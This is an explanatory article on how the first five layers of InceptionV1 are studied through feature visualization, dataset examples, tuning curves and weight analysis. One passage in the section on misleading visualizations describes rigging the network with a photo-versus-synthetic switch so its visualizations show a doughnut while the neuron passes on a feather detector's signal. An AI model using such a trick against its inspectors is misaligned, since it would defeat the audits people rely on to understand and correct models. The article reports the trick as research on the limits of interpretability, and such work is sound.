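# Early vision in InceptionV1: what the first five convolutional layers compute and how they are studied

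## The network, its first five layers, and the case for starting there

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is a neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. A team based mainly at Google built it for the 2014 ImageNet image recognition competition, which it won. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI went through the network neuron by neuron to find out what each one responds to and how the connections between neurons produce that response. They started with the first five layers, which contain 1,056 neurons and which they called early vision. Neurons in the first layer respond to little more than edges and patches of colour. By the fifth layer, neurons detect curves, spirals, the boundaries of objects and, crudely, very small heads.

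### What a convolutional layer does

InceptionV1 receives an image as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers at each pixel for red, green and blue. The values for each color form a channel. The first layer slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across the three channels. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the number underneath it, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. This operation is a convolution, and the sum is large where the patch of image resembles the pattern of weights.

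A 3×3 filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right detects vertical edges that are bright on the right. Its weighted sum of the pixels is 3 over a patch that is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right, and −3 if black and white are swapped. Over plain grey, the sum is 0 because the left and right columns cancel.

Next comes the ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The 3 survives and the −3 becomes 0, so an edge with its bright side on the left leaves no trace in this filter's output. Written out, the output of filter k at position (i, j) is

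y_k(i, j) = ReLU( b_k + Σ_c Σ_(u,v) w_k,c(u, v) · x_c(s·i + u, s·j + v) )

where x_c is input channel c, w_k,c holds the filter's weights for that channel, b_k is the bias, and u and v run over the filter's width and height. The number s is the stride, the distance the filter moves between one position and the next. A stride of 2 halves the width and height of the output.

Each filter produces a grid, and these grids are the input channels of the next layer. In research on InceptionV1, a "neuron" is one such channel, meaning one filter applied at every position. Some layers also have max pooling between them, which has no weights. It slides a window over each channel separately and keeps only the largest value inside, which shrinks the grid and discards the exact position of the strongest response. Fergus's New York University lecture slides, *Introduction to Convolutional Networks*, give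 this sequence as the general recipe: convolve, rectify, pool, and train the filters by back-propagating the classification error. Back-propagation calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error, so that training can adjust every weight to reduce it.

InceptionV1 was trained to reduce errors in labelling photographs. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu et al., 2014) describes a training set of about 1.2 million ImageNet images, each with one of 1,000 labels. Some of the distinctions are fine, such as that between a Siberian husky and an Eskimo dog, but no label mentions an edge, a curve or a texture. An earlier model based on the primate visual cortex used fixed Gabor filters (small patches of oriented light and dark stripes) at several sizes. InceptionV1 learned all its filters, so any edge and curve detectors it contains developed because they helped reduce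 errors in labelling things like dogs, cars and teapots.

The winning entry combined seven trained copies of the network and averaged their predictions over 144 crops of each image. Its top five guesses missed the correct label 6.67% of the time. A single copy given one crop per image had a top-five error of 10.07%. Interpretability research studies a single network, and *Summit* (2019), a paper on visualizing large image classifiers, reports a top-five accuracy of 89.5% for it.

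### The five layers

The first three layers, conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2, are ordinary convolutions. The fourth and fifth, mixed3a and mixed3b, are "inception modules", in which several convolutions of different sizes run side by side. The last column of the table gives the receptive field, the patch of the input image that can affect a neuron at one position.

| Layer | Filters | Output grid | Neurons | Largest receptive field |
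|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7, stride 2 | 112×112 | 64 | 7 pixels |
| conv2d1 | 1×1, stride 1 | 56×56 | 64 | 11 pixels |
| conv2d2 | 3×3, stride 1 | 56×56 | 192 | 19 pixels |
| mixed3a | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 and pooling branches | 28×28 | 256 | 59 pixels |
| mixed3b | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 and pooling branches | 28×28 | 480 | 91 pixels |

Max pooling with a 3×3 window and a stride of 2 comes after conv2d0, again after conv2d2, and once more after mixed3b.

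A 1×1 convolution covers a single grid position but extends through all the input channels, so each conv2d1 neuron is a weighted mixture of the 64 conv2d0 neurons at that position. It can combine "edge, bright side right" with "edge, bright side left", but not features at different positions, except where the preceding pooling has already blurred them together.

Each mixed layer passes its input through four parallel branches. The first is a 1×1 convolution. The second and third each begin with a 1×1 bottleneck convolution, which reduces the number of channels, followed by a 3×3 convolution in one branch and a 5×5 convolution in the other. The fourth pools over a 3×3 window and then applies a 1×1 convolution. The layer's output is the four sets of channels stacked together. In mixed3a the branches contribute 64, 128, 32 and 32 neurons, for a total of 256. In mixed3b they contribute 128, 192,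 96 and 64, for a total of 480. The five layers therefore have 64 + 64 + 192 + 256 + 480 = 1,056 neurons.

The designers used branches because visual information comes at different scales, and they wanted the next layer to be able to draw on several scales at once. They used bottlenecks to reduce computation. The 5×5 branch of mixed3a has 192 input channels and 32 output channels, so a direct convolution would need 5 × 5 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. Reducing the input to 16 channels first takes 3,072 weights, and the 5×5 convolution then takes 12,800, for a total of 15,872, about a tenth as many. The theory behind the design concerned approximating sparse networks with dense parts, but Szegedy and colleagues thought it questionable whether the network's success was due to the principles that had guided its design.

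The count of 1,056 excludes the 272 bottleneck channels inside the two mixed layers. It includes conv2d1, although the architecture table that Szegedy and colleagues published has no row for that layer and lists its 64 filters as a bottleneck, the "reduce" step before conv2d2. The count therefore depends slightly on which convolutions are treated as layers.

The table's weight count for the first layer also does not match the layer's filter sizes. Sixty-four 7×7 filters over three colours should have 9,408 weights, but the table lists 2.7 thousand. The lower figure would fit a first layer that reduces computation by working in two steps: eight 7×7 filters for each colour, then 64 filters of size 1×1 across the resulting 24 channels, for 1,176 + 1,536 = 2,712 weights. The listed 34 million operations fit that reading too, but it is a guess, because Szegedy and colleagues describe no such step.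 For the other four layers, the listed weights agree with the filter sizes if K stands for 1,024.

InceptionV1 also contains a step missing from the table, local response normalization, which scales down a neuron's output where neighbouring channels are active at the same position. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, compared the original TensorFlow model with a widely used PyTorch copy. The copy handled this step slightly differently, which changed the model's behaviour significantly. Claims about a numbered neuron carry over to a copy only if the weights and every step between them are identical, so the first thing to do with a copy is to feed it and the original the same images and compare the outputs.

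### How much of the image one neuron covers

The receptive fields in the table follow from the filter widths and strides. A filter k positions wide adds (k − 1) times the step to the receptive field, where the step is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring positions in the filter's input. Each stride of 2 doubles the step for later layers.

A conv2d0 filter is 7 pixels wide, and its stride sets the step between neighboring positions to 2 pixels. The first pooling window is 3 positions wide, so it adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels, for a total of 11, and doubles the step to 4. The 1×1 filters of conv2d1 add nothing. The 3×3 filters of conv2d2 add 2 × 4 = 8, for 19. The second pooling adds another 8, for 27, and doubles the step to 8. This larger step makes the width grow faster. The 5×5 branch of mixed3a adds 4 × 8 = 32, for 59, and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b adds another 32, for 91.

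These are maximum widths. In mixed3a, a neuron in the 1×1 branch covers only 27 pixels across, and one in the 3×3 or pooling branch covers 43. In mixed3b, the widths are 59 pixels for the 1×1 branch and 75 for the other two. Local response normalization doesn't add to these widths, because it compares channels at a single position.

A neuron in early vision can therefore respond to a square of at most 91 by 91 pixels, about a sixth of the image's area, which limits what it can detect. The curve detectors in mixed3b, for instance, respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. A full circle of that radius would be about 120 pixels across and would not fit, so these neurons detect arcs.

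### Where early vision stops

The fifth layer, mixed3b, contains both simple and complex feature detectors. Many of its neurons are as simple as those in earlier layers. For example, some respond to one colour in the centre of their receptive field and a different colour around it. Others combine several cues to find the boundary between two objects, whatever the objects are, and a few respond to something like a small head. Complex features are more prominent in the next layer, mixed4a, where detectors for recognizable things begin to appear and the curve detectors of mixed3b feed into neurons for complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry.

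"Early vision" is best understood as a convenient stretch of the network that could have ended a layer sooner or later. The architecture gives some support for ending it after mixed3b, because the third pooling step comes next and reduces the grid from 28×28 to 14×14. During training, the designers also attached an auxiliary classifier to mixed4a (and another to mixed4d), with its error weighted at 0.3, to strengthen the training signal for the lower layers. Still, the boundary is not a natural one, and some mixed4a neurons are larger versions of a detector type already present in mixed3a. *Summit* divided the network differently, taking the nine mixed layers, from mixed3a to mixed5b, as its primary layers and leaving out the three plain convolutions. Gorton kept the OpenAI group's five layers and their name.

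### The Circuits project

The study of these layers was part of the Circuits project, published as a series of short articles in the online journal *Distill*. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) opened the series with *Zoom In*, which makes three claims.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" proposed three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. A feature here is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and often a single neuron is enough. The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, and that people can study these circuits rigorously. A circuit is a small part of the network, made up of some features, often fewer than a dozen, and the weights between them. The third claim, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

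The group called all three claims speculative. They modeled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, two of which have lasted and one of which was badly wrong. They had detailed case studies for features and circuits, but only what they described as anecdotes for universality. They had found curve detectors and a few other simple features in every vision model they had examined carefully. They thought circuits research could continue if universality proved false, but it would have to focus on a few important models, much as anatomists would have to focus on a few species if every species had an unrelated body plan.

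The researchers liked circuits because claims about them can be proven wrong. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reported such a test in a later part of the network. When the researchers removed a neuron that detects an animal's head and neck facing right, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right.

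### Why begin at the beginning

Olah argued in the same talk that reverse engineering a network requires understanding the neurons first and then the weights between them, because the weights make sense only once the neurons do. A weight of 0.8 from neuron 17 to neuron 203 can't be interpreted without knowing what the two neurons detect. The first layer is the exception because its inputs are pixels, so its weights can be displayed as small coloured pictures. Starting there, researchers can describe the 64 neurons of conv2d0, use those descriptions to interpret the weights of conv2d1, and continue upwards without relying on a layer they haven't yet explained.

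The circuits are also shallow, so explaining any mixed3b neuron means tracing it back through only four earlier layers to the image.

Because convolution applies each filter across the whole grid, the roughly 2.2 million numbers that the five layers produce for a single image come from only 1,056 filters. Each filter counts as one neuron, so nobody needs to examine the vertical-edge detector in the top left corner separately from the one in the middle. A few people can look at about a thousand neurons one by one, and even the whole network, with around 10,000 by the group's count, seemed within reach of a collective effort. The connections are much harder to examine one by one. Multiplying out the filter sizes gives about 675,000 weights in the five layers, roughly a tenth of the network's total, and there are 122,880 pairs of one mixed3a and one mixed3b neuron.

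The group also started with the early layers because their features seemed the most likely to recur in other models, so work on one network from 2014 might not have to be repeated for the next.

### Whether easy layers say anything about hard ones

One objection to starting here is that these advantages are particular to early vision. If the first layers are easy to explain because they are few, shallow and close to the pixels, we may learn little from explaining them about the many deeper layers that follow.

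The group's own figures support this. In the 2020 talk Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision. If the two figures measure the same thing, early vision accounts for about 850 of the 3,000, and the group understood only about a quarter of the neurons in the rest of the network. The gap may partly reflect where they had spent their time. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, also contributed to it. Olah and colleagues pointed out that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Olah also noted that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack meaningful features, so how easily a layer can be explained may depend on the network's task as well as the layer's depth.

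However, the group traced some circuits well beyond early vision. One spans four layers and combines separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads into a detector for both. These examples show that the approach can work in later layers, but not how often it does.

Nick Cammarata, one of the original researchers and now at Goodfire, reopened the question in October 2026 by returning to InceptionV1. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he recalls that almost none of the neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret. He now attributes this to faults in the 2014 architecture and to weak tools. He reports that 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons are easily interpretable with later design improvements and the same model size and training data. If that holds up, the late layers were hard to interpret for reasons that had little to do with their position in the network, and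 the objection is much weaker. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Critics quoted by the news site Newsroom America (2026), in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post...*, were harsher. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

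Two of the large industrial teams have moved away from the ambition, which began with InceptionV1, of reverse engineering whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems with a more direct bearing on safety. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose long-term aim had been to understand the mechanisms of models in full. A complete account has proven difficult, and the team now favours work that could help with safety at once or within about 18 months. The change is partly a matter of urgency, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a human reader to check.

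## Examining a single neuron

Studying a single neuron starts with a copy of InceptionV1 that behaves like the original. Lucid, a visualization library for TensorFlow, loads the model in two lines of code and gives access to each layer by name, including its values before the ReLU. Researchers who prefer PyTorch need a port, which may behave differently from the original. Gorton found an altered normalization step in Lucent, a PyTorch library for feature visualization, and corrected it before using the model.

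The step in question is local response normalization. In PyTorch's *LocalResponseNorm*, the output for channel c is

b_c = a_c · (k + (α/n) · Σ a²)^(−β)

where the sum runs over a window of n channels around c, and k, α and β are constants. TensorFlow's version multiplies the sum by α without dividing by n. Suppose five neighbouring channels all have an activation of 100, the window is five channels wide, and the constants are PyTorch's defaults (k = 1, α = 0.0001, β = 0.75). The middle channel comes out at 59 by PyTorch's formula and at 26 by TensorFlow's. Gorton doesn't say exactly what differed in Lucent, but copying α across unchanged would cause an error of this kind.

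Comparing the two models layer by layer, from the image upwards and with the same pixel scaling, can locate such an error. Rounding causes tiny differences everywhere, while a fault causes a sudden jump in the difference at the first layer it affects. If conv2d0 matches and conv2d1 doesn't, the fault is in the weights of conv2d1 or in the pooling and normalization before it. Comparing only the final labels is a weaker test, because a copy can label most photographs correctly while its individual neurons respond differently.

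### Making a feature visualization

Training adjusts a network's weights to suit a set of images. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image to suit one neuron. It starts from random noise, uses back-propagation to calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the neuron, and moves the image in the direction that raises the activation. After many such steps the noise turns into a pattern. For neuron k, the usual objective is the average activation over all N positions in its channel:

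maximize over x: (1/N) · Σ_(i,j) a_k(i, j; x)

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used this channel objective for most of its images. The alternative is to maximize the activation at a single position, which gives one copy of the pattern instead of many. Lucid's examples optimize the value before the ReLU. If the starting noise leaves the neuron below zero everywhere, the ReLU's output is flat and there is no gradient to follow.

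Done naively, this produces an image full of fine, meaningless noise that nonetheless excites the neuron, so the image that scores highest on the objective can be the least informative. Strided convolutions and pooling contribute to the noise by creating checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and InceptionV1 has three such steps before mixed3a. In Lucid's tutorial, 512 steps without any countermeasure brought the objective for one mixed4a neuron to 2,420. Shifting the image at random by up to two pixels before each step lowered the result to 1,853, and stronger shifts, rotations and changes of size lowered it to 1,196.

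Random transformations of this kind are a form of regularization, which means constraining the image to keep it reasonable. They work because fine noise stops exciting the neuron once the noise shifts slightly. Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels also removes noise, but it suppresses real edges too, which is a serious drawback when studying an edge detector. Researchers can also train a second model on photographs and search only among images that it scores as natural. This gives the most realistic pictures, but nobody can be sure which details came from the neuron and which from the second model.

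The way the program stores the image can also affect the result. *Feature Visualization* represents images as sums of waves (a Fourier representation), scales them so that coarse and fine waves have equal energy, and removes the correlations between colours. This doesn't change which image is best, but the search takes a different path and may end at a different local peak. For another mixed4a neuron in Lucid's tutorial, the objective after 512 steps was 809 with ordinary pixels and 1,191 with this representation. The published images took 2,560 steps with Adam, a standard optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step the program padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, and cropped the padding.

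One optimized image may display only one of the things a neuron responds to. To look for others, the researchers optimized several images together and added a diversity term that rewards them for being different. They first summarized each image by a Gram matrix G, whose entry for channels i and j is the sum over positions of the product of the two activations. This records which channels are active together but not where. The diversity term is then

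C = −Σ_a Σ_(b≠a) cos(G_a, G_b)

where cos is the cosine similarity between the matrices of images a and b, each treated as a long vector. Mixed4a:143 shows why this is useful. Its single visualization had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. The diverse set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the neuron mostly responds to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. The pressure to differ can also introduce irrelevant details, so an odd element in one of the images isn't proof of a second meaning.

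### What the image shows about causes

Photographs of dogs' eyes usually contain dogs' faces, so photographs that strongly activate a neuron may not show whether it detects eyes or faces. Optimization can separate the two, because it need not add a face if eyes are enough. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), another article in the Circuits series, slightly overstates this argument when it claims that every pixel that differs from the starting noise does so because the change made the neuron fire more. The regularization also shapes the image, and in a Fourier representation changing one wave alters pixels everywhere.

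The image shows that a certain pattern is enough to excite the neuron. It doesn't show most of the neuron's other behaviour, such as how often it fires on real photographs, what makes it fire at half strength, and what suppresses it.

### Dataset examples from the whole range

Real photographs fill some of these gaps. Researchers run the training images through the network, record the neuron's activation at each position, and cut out the patch that the position covers. For a neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, the crop is 91 pixels wide. Without cropping, a person may explain the activation by something elsewhere in the photograph that the neuron couldn't have detected.

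The examples that activate a neuron most strongly are the easiest to collect, but like feature visualization, they show only the top of the neuron's range. If a neuron responded to curves at full strength and to fur at a third of that, the top nine crops would all show curves. Gorton therefore divided the range between zero and the highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and drew random examples from each. With a maximum of 500, the intervals would be 0 to 50, 50 to 100, and so on.

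Equal intervals are better than a plain random sample, which would contain hardly any strong responses because most positions in a photograph, such as those on a blank background, produce small activations. However, ten equally full rows of crops hide how rare the strong responses are, so it helps to record how many positions fall in each interval.

### Artificial stimuli and tuning curves

Once the visualization and the dataset examples suggest what a neuron detects, a researcher can draw images that vary one property at a time, such as the angle of an edge, and plot the neuron's response. The plot is called a tuning curve and is a standard tool in neuroscience. Photographs are less suitable for this because they don't come with measurements of such properties, and in real scenes many properties vary together.

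The 3×3 vertical-edge filter from the previous section, with −1 in its left column and +1 in its right, has a tuning curve that is easy to calculate. For a smooth ramp whose brightness rises by 0.25 per pixel in a direction θ, measured from the horizontal, the filter's weighted sum is 1.5 · cos θ. The response is therefore 1.5 when the ramp brightens towards the right, 1.3 at 30 degrees, 0.75 at 60 degrees, and zero from 90 to 270 degrees, where the ReLU removes the negative values. The filter responds most strongly to its preferred direction, but it also responds to every direction less than 90 degrees away.

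Varying a second property of the stimulus shows whether a result depends on an arbitrary choice. For neurons that seemed to prefer fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, the Circuits researchers varied both the orientation of the boundary and the ratio between the two frequencies, so they could check the preferred orientation at many ratios instead of one. Gorton reported responses to drawn curves in standard deviations of the neuron's activation, which shows how unusual a response is compared with the neuron's responses to photographs.

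Drawn stimuli can introduce artifacts. The textures in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* consisted of waves at right angles, so they changed slightly when rotated, and a neuron could have responded to that change. A tuning curve also covers only the properties that the experimenter chose to vary.

### How much the images help people

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers based mainly in Tübingen tested whether feature visualizations help people predict what a neuron will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants nine images that strongly activated an InceptionV1 neuron and nine that had the opposite effect. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the neuron strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the first experiment, the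 ten participants were right 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% of the time with photographs, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 72% and 91%. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference.

The result partly supports both sides, since synthetic images were informative but photographs were more so. Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs that strongly activated the neuron. Borowski and colleagues replied that the method is meant to explain how networks respond to natural images. They had also made the task as easy as they could by choosing test photographs from opposite extremes of the neuron's activation range.

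*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether synthetic images help people understand what causes a neuron to activate. The researchers made two copies of photographs that strongly activated a neuron and covered part of each copy with a 90-by-90-pixel square, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the neuron more. Someone who knows what causes the activation should do well at this. Across 323 crowdworkers, accuracy was 68% with synthetic images, 66 to 67% with other kinds of reference image, and 60% with none. Choosing the copy with the main object uncovered, which requires no knowledge of the neuron, scored 63%.

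However, this experiment is a poor guide to early vision. Only two of the nine layers it sampled, mixed3a and mixed3b, are among the first five. The square was almost as wide as the largest patch that any mixed3b neuron can respond to. The experiment also averaged each neuron's activation over the whole image, and an edge or texture detector may be active in dozens of places, most of them outside the square.

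*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether bigger or newer networks are easier to understand. More than 1,900 people did a version of the 2020 task on 767 neurons from nine models, ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. None of the other models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on all nine.

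They then made the task harder for two of the other models by drawing the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations instead of the highest. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic images it fell almost to chance. Seeing only a neuron's extremes seems to teach people little about its ordinary behaviour, which is a good reason to sample examples as Gorton did. Cammarata's 2026 report on newer designs suggests the opposite, though it concerns only the last layer.

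### Visualizations that mislead

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations show anything. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that could tell photographs from synthetic images 99.49% of the time, and used it as a switch. A rigged neuron passed on a feather detector's signal when given a photograph and a doughnut detector's signal during visualization, so the resulting picture showed a doughnut. Rigging the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This is a problem for an auditor who relies on a model supplied by somebody else, but less of a worry for research on a network released years before anyone had thought of the trick.

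Geirhos and colleagues' test of the unaltered network is more relevant here. They made visualizations for the output classes and compared the activity these caused in each layer with the activity caused by photographs. Through the first two thirds of the network, a visualization of a class caused activity no more like that from photographs of the class than photographs of unrelated classes did. The synthetic image of a cat therefore activated the "cat" output through different processing from a photograph of a cat. Early vision lies within those two thirds, but the experiment didn't visualize any early neurons. Geirhos and colleagues also accept that a good visualization may have different low-level features from a photograph.

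Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well a neuron's response to a new image can be predicted from the images that produce its highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min. Guessing the midpoint of f_max and f_min is never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. For neural networks in general, no method that uses only those two images can guarantee a smaller error, because for any neuron there is another with the same extremes and different behaviour in between. The same holds for functions restricted to be monotonic or convex. These are worst-case results, and they don't show that trained neurons are usually this hard to predict. They recommend using visualizations to explore an explanation, but not to confirm it.

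The Circuits researchers had already described a fairly modest role for the images, though not in reply to the critics. *Feature Visualization* warned that the method would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) called the images "automatic variable names for neurons". Someone reverse engineering a compiled program has to name the values in its registers to keep track of them, and a small picture does the same for a neuron in a diagram of weights. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* had gone further and treated the images as evidence about causes, but the experiments support little more than using them as names. A wrong name can do damage, since it carries over into the explanation of every later neuron that uses the misnamed neuron as an input.

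### What negative values can add

Ten intervals between zero and the maximum leave out every image that pushes a neuron below zero. The ReLU discards these negative values, but Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, found that they are easy to interpret in conv2d0. The images that inhibit a neuron most are roughly those that excite it most with the colours reversed, so a neuron excited by orange above black is inhibited by black above orange. This is because, before the ReLU, a conv2d0 neuron computes a bias b plus a weighted sum s of the pixels. If the pixel values are centred on zero, reversing the colours changes b + s into b − s.

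Later layers receive inputs that have already been through a ReLU, so this symmetry disappears. Hamblin and colleagues showed 48 people six exciting images for a feature and asked them to pick the most inhibiting image from a set of nine. People did significantly better on features from conv2d0 than on those from mixed4a or mixed5a. The features were directions found by clustering each layer's activity, so the result doesn't carry over directly to single neurons. The experiment also didn't cover the layers between conv2d0 and mixed4a.

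For those layers, a strongly negative value is less informative than a value near zero that results from large positive and negative contributions nearly canceling. Suppose a neuron's inputs contribute +300 and −310. The total is −10, the ReLU outputs zero, and the neuron appears to ignore an image that would have excited it strongly without the negative weights. A patch of plain sky might also give −10, from contributions of +2 and −12. Hamblin and colleagues call images like the first maximally tense. To find such images, they multiplied each activation in an earlier layer by the gradient of the neuron's value with respect to it, and summed the positive and negative products separately. They then selected images with large contributions of both signs and a total just below zero. In mixed3b:379, a curve detector, the opposing contributions sometimes came from two curves in different places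 and sometimes from different channels at the same place.

Such images show how the negative weights stop the neuron from firing at things that resemble its preferred stimulus. They can also mislead, because when a network stores more features than it has neurons, called superposition, unrelated features interfere, and large positive and negative contributions can cancel for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function. Hamblin and colleagues reproduced this in small artificial networks. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, the same images produced large contributions for many different neurons, as interference would. The overlap was much smaller in the early layers, so a tense image there is more likely to reveal something about the neuron itself.

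## Reading the weights between neurons

The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four dimensions: relative x position, relative y position, input channel and output channel. Conv2d2 applies 3×3 filters to 64 input channels and produces 192 output channels, so its array has 3 × 3 × 64 × 192 = 110,592 entries. Fixing the output channel leaves the 576 weights of one neuron. Fixing the input channel as well leaves a single 3×3 grid, which is easy to draw. Researchers had often published pictures of first-layer weights, but *Visualizing Weights* reports that no earlier work was known to have translated the weights between hidden layers into meaningful algorithms.

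### Drawing one neuron's inputs

A conv2d2 neuron has 64 grids, one per input, and a mixed3b neuron can have 256. The Circuits researchers ranked the inputs by the L2 norm of their grids, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A 3×3 grid with columns of −1, 0 and +1 has a norm of √6, or about 2.4, even though its weights sum to zero. A grid with 0.5 in every cell has a norm of 1.5. Squaring removes the signs, so inputs that inhibit the neuron rank as high as those that excite it equally strongly.

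The next step is to draw the top few grids, with one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones, and to label the input and output neurons with feature visualizations. A positive weight in the upper left cell means that the output neuron fires more when the input feature appears above and to the left of the centre of the output neuron's receptive field. If the input neuron detects horizontal lines, and the weights are positive along the middle row and negative above and below it, the output neuron responds more to a single horizontal line than to a stack of them.

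The array can also be divided by position. Each cell of the grid has its own list of weights over all the input neurons, and feature visualization can turn that list into a picture of what excites the neuron there. For a car detector deeper in the network, the pictures show windows in the upper cells and wheels in the lower ones. This method summarizes a neuron in one small grid of pictures, but it fails when a single position responds to several very different things.

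### Bottlenecks and pooling branches

In the mixed layers, most of the connections pass through a bottleneck, whose channels are often polysemantic and difficult to label. The researchers therefore skipped over these channels by multiplying the weights on either side of them:

W(u, v, c, k) = Σ_m B(c, m) · F(u, v, m, k)

Here B(c, m) is the weight from input channel c to bottleneck channel m, and F(u, v, m, k) is the weight from m to output neuron k at position (u, v). In the architecture table by Szegedy and colleagues, the 5×5 branch of mixed3b takes 256 channels from mixed3a, reduces them to 32 in the bottleneck, and outputs 96. B therefore has 256 × 32 = 8,192 weights and F has 5 × 5 × 32 × 96 = 76,800, for a total of 84,992. The product W has 5 × 5 × 256 × 96 = 614,400 entries, about seven times as many.

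Those entries can't vary independently. At each of the 25 positions, W is a 256×96 matrix with rank at most 32, because all of its columns are linear combinations of the 32 columns of B. The same B applies at every position, so all 96 neurons take input from the same 32 combinations of mixed3a neurons. The 3×3 branch is less constrained because its bottleneck has 128 channels.

The product is also only an approximation, since the network applies a ReLU to the bottleneck channels. Suppose one of these channels computes A − B from two input neurons and passes the result to an output neuron with a weight of 1. The expanded weights are +1 for A and −1 for B. If A is 0 and B is 5, these weights give a contribution of −5, but the ReLU turns the channel's −5 into 0, so the actual contribution is 0. Through this channel, B can cancel A but can't inhibit the output neuron by itself, and the diagram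 doesn't show whether a negative weight means cancellation or direct inhibition.

In the pooling branch, each input has one weight, which the researchers drew in all nine cells of the pooling window. The grid correctly shows where the input can have an effect, but summing its cells gives the wrong contribution. If the weight is 0.6 and the input neuron has an activation of 5 at all nine positions, the contribution is 0.6 × 5 = 3, while summing over the grid would give 27. Copying the weight also triples its L2 norm, which doesn't matter when ranking the inputs of one neuron but does when ranking a mixed3a neuron's outputs across different branches.

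### Expanded weights across several layers

Continuing the same multiplication through further layers gives expanded weights, which describe how a neuron depends on features two or more layers back. Mixed3b:208 detects black and white in the centre of its receptive field, and its strongest inputs are mixed3a neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. Expanding the weights back to conv2d2 shows more simply that these inputs together detect the absence of colour in the centre.

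Multiplying the arrays by hand is awkward, especially with pooling and parallel branches, so the researchers calculated expanded weights from gradients. They removed each non-linear step or replaced it with the closest linear one. In the resulting linear model, a neuron's value is a constant plus a sum Σ w·x over the activations x of an earlier layer, and the gradient with respect to each x is w. One backward pass from a single position of the output neuron therefore gives all its expanded weights for that layer, whatever the input image. The researchers also did not need to know how the program stores the weights.

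*High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges that a network without its non-linearities isn't a great approximation of the original, and interprets the expanded weights as counterfactual influence, meaning how the later neuron would have changed if the neurons in between had been active. This interpretation is sensible, but it leaves out how often those neurons are active and whether they are ever active together. Positive and negative routes can also cancel. If an input excites one intermediate neuron as strongly as it inhibits another, and both excite the output neuron equally, the input's expanded weight is zero even though it affects the output neuron through both routes. This happens with some boundary detectors.

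*Visualizing Weights* suggests three alternatives for such cases. A researcher can calculate the gradient for one image with the ReLUs left in place, find the largest gradient that any image can produce between the two neurons, or collect gradients over many images and factor them into a few typical cases. All three depend on images, so the result no longer comes from the weights alone.

Expanding weights over several layers tends to produce smooth patterns of positive and negative lobes, which the researchers compared to electron orbitals but didn't know how to interpret. Some of the smoothness may come from the arithmetic, since combining several small filters tends to blur their details.

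### Grouping inputs with one-sided NMF

A neuron with 256 inputs has too many grids to study individually, but many inputs may have nearly the same spatial pattern. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) can group them. The researcher arranges the weights in a matrix W with one column per input channel and one row per combination of output neuron and position, and approximates it as

W ≈ S · C, with every entry of C ≥ 0

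Each row of C is a channel factor, which lists how much each input neuron belongs to a group. The matching column of S is the spatial factor, which gives the group's weight at each position. In the one-sided version, the channel factors must be non-negative, but the spatial factors can have either sign because a group can excite the neuron in one place and inhibit it in another. For six neurons with 3×3 grids and 192 input channels, W has 54 × 192 = 10,368 entries. With two components, S and C together have 54 × 2 + 2 × 192 = 492.

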